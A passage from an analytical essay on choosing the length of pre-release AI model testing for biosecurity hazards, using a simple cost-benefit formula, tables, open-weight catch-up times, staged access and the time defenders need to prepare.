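Testing should continue until another week is worth no more than it costs. That happens when (L/τ) × e^(−T/τ) falls to 1, which gives:

best length = τ × ln(L/τ)

The formula applies when L is greater than τ. Otherwise even the first week costs more than it is likely to save.

With τ = 4 and L = 40, the best length is 9.2 weeks. Testers would still miss the hazard one time in ten, because the chance of missing it at the best length is always τ/L. Halving L to 20 cuts the best length to 6.4 weeks. Doubling τ to 8, with L still at 40, raises it to 12.9 weeks, since slower testers need longer to find the same thing. But when L is 40, the best length never exceeds about 15 weeks, however slow the testers are, and once τ reaches 40, testing isn't worth starting.

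The historical baseline affects L. If a release gives people a capability four years early, they have four extra years in which they could misuse it. Suppose each of those years adds 10 to L. The next table keeps τ at 4.

| Years by which release brings the capability forward | L | Best length of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.7 weeks |
| 2 | 20 | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 40 | 9.2 weeks |
| 13 | 130 | 13.9 weeks |

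The bottom row uses the median time that the techniques Jackson and colleagues studied took to reach beginners, and the row above it is close to their forecast for a technique invented in 2020. Both are upper limits because they assume the model gives beginners access to a technique as soon as specialists have it. The baseline falls by more than two-thirds between these rows, but the best length falls by only a third.

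Errors in the historical record therefore have a fairly small effect on how long testing should take. Because of truncation bias, the true forecast could be 6.8 years, the figure from the older techniques alone, rather than 4.3, which would lengthen testing from 9.5 weeks to 11.3. A tenfold error in the harm per year would change the length of testing by about nine weeks, and nobody has a good estimate of that harm. More research into the history of laboratory techniques would help, but it wouldn't settle how long to test by itself.

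The table uses the same inputs to compare the three periods from the American debate. The last three columns give the net benefit in weeks of delay cost, again with τ = 4.

| Testing period | Chance of finding the hazard | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 39% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 13.7 |
| 30 days | 66% | 2.3 | 8.9 | 22.0 |
| 90 days | 96% | −3.3 | 6.3 | 25.5 |

Thirty days of testing is the best of the three options in two columns and never the worst, so it is a reasonable compromise if one rule has to cover every model. But it finds only two-thirds of hazards. Ninety days is better for the most worrying models but worse than no testing for the least worrying ones, which is a good reason to vary the testing period with the risk.

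### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that there is a hazard to find. If a developer thinks the chance of a hazard is only one in five, it should use a fifth of L, which shortens testing from 9.2 weeks to 2.8. Quick tests can change that estimate on the first day. A model that scores far below its predecessor on every relevant question set might need little further testing, while one that scores far above it would justify the longer trial. A developer can set the length of testing after seeing the quick results, provided it decided beforehand how it would respond to them.

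In real tests, the chance of success varies from week to week. If testers need two weeks to connect tools and fix errors before they can find anything, the best length of testing rises from 9.2 to 11.2 weeks. An eight-week laboratory trial may produce nothing useful until it ends, so stopping it after seven weeks could waste most of the effort.

Some hazards will escape every test. Reed, in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and says that safety evaluations rely on knowledge from past mistakes. If the available tests can find only half of all hazards, however long they run, L is in effect halved and the best length of testing falls to 6.4 weeks. Worse tests mean less testing because repeating a test that can't find the problem only adds delay. Developers in that position should spend the money on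 better tests or make the release easier to reverse.

The formula also counts the full benefit of testing as soon as a hazard is found, allowing no time for repairs and retesting. It omits false alarms, which take up time and may lead to unnecessary restrictions. It also treats every week of delay as equally harmful, when a week's delay could do far more harm during an outbreak.

The best testing time also depends on whose costs are counted. L compares harm to everyone with the cost of delay to everyone, but a company counts its own lost sales, including those that other companies gain. If each week of delay costs the company twice as much as it costs society, and the company weighs the harm fairly, it will choose 6.4 weeks of testing where society would prefer 9.2. This gap would exist even if everyone at the company were honest and careful.

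Spending more on testing can shorten it. Four fully independent teams would cut τ from four weeks to one and the best length of testing to 3.7 weeks, with a 2.5 per cent chance of missing the hazard. Even if the teams' work overlaps, hiring more testers is often a better response to an urgent launch than stopping early.

Staged access can justify longer testing while reducing the benefits lost to delay. Suppose vetted laboratories receive the model after three weeks and account for half of its benefits. Each later week of delay then loses half as much benefit, so it becomes worth testing for 12 weeks in all before the public gets access. The delay loses 7.5 weeks' worth of benefits in total (three full weeks plus nine half weeks), compared with 9.2 if everyone waits together. The chance of missing the hazard falls from 10 per cent to 5. This ignores any harm that the vetted users might do,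 and the approach works only if they are the people who benefit most from early access.

### When rivals catch up

Waiting stops helping once someone else offers the same capability. By Epoch AI's four-month estimate, open-weight developers would offer it after about 17 weeks. If a developer holds its model back for nine weeks and an open-weight rival keeps to its own schedule, the rival's version would appear about eight weeks after the developer's release. If the developer waits longer than 17 weeks, the open-weight version would come out first.

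Four months is only a rough guide. Epoch AI put the lag at about three months in October 2025, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026. Rivals that have to study the new model first can't start catching up to it until it is released. Many people will also have to wait for a model small enough to run on their own computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models within a year.

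The lag limits the embargo and also reduces L. Suppose an open-weight developer will release an equivalent model in four months without testing it. Another developer's release then brings the capability forward by at most a third of a year, whatever the history of laboratory techniques suggests. At 10 units a year, L is 3.3, which is less than τ, so the optimal testing time under the formula is zero. Even a lag of seven months would justify only about a week and a half of testing.

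Every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody tests. Together they would still bring the capability forward by four years. If a rule required all of them to test, and their tests worked equally well, L would return to 40 and the best length of testing to 9.2 weeks. This is a better argument for mandatory testing than distrust of any particular company. It suggests that exempting open-weight developers would weaken the case for testing anyone else.

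A developer acting alone still has some reason to test. If it finds a hazard, it can warn its rivals, who may not have looked for it, and give defenders a few months' notice of what open-weight models will be able to do. The formula doesn't include either benefit.

### Time for defenders

Defenders may need more time than testers. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, Wittmann and colleagues spent ten months developing and distributing a fix for a weakness they had found in the screening of DNA orders. Ten months is more than twice the open-weight lag and more than four times the 9.2 weeks in the example. If a developer waited that long, others would probably release the capability first.

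Defenders therefore have to start before the final tests end, preferably before they begin. Developers could share the forecasts they make under the EU's Code with screening companies and public-health laboratories, and later give them an unfinished version of the model. Four months of notice during training and a two-month embargo would give defenders six months before release, and only the embargo would delay the release.

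Early access to a model can create a lot of work. Trump and colleagues report that the first 50 or so partners to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and that Anthropic then gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. At that scale, people can find flaws faster than they can check and repair them. Repairs could be slower still in biology, because the people who would make them are scattered among many institutions and have no settled procedure for dealing with a danger that a model has revealed.

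SecureBio calls the Mythos release an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. It wants evaluators to have regular access to new models and developers to have some legal protection if they test early and act on the results. That protection would give companies less reason to avoid looking for problems.

Trump and colleagues suggest practising before a crisis. In one pilot, DNA-screening companies would learn how a new model challenges their systems and update them in response. Other pilots would cover diagnosis and disease surveillance, and vaccines and treatments. Each would publish its methods, an audit summary and a list of improved defences. If organisers also recorded how long each step took, developers could base their plans on more than one ten-month example. A screening team that had practised enough to finish in three months could complete its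 work before open-weight models caught up, provided the developer contacted it on the first day.
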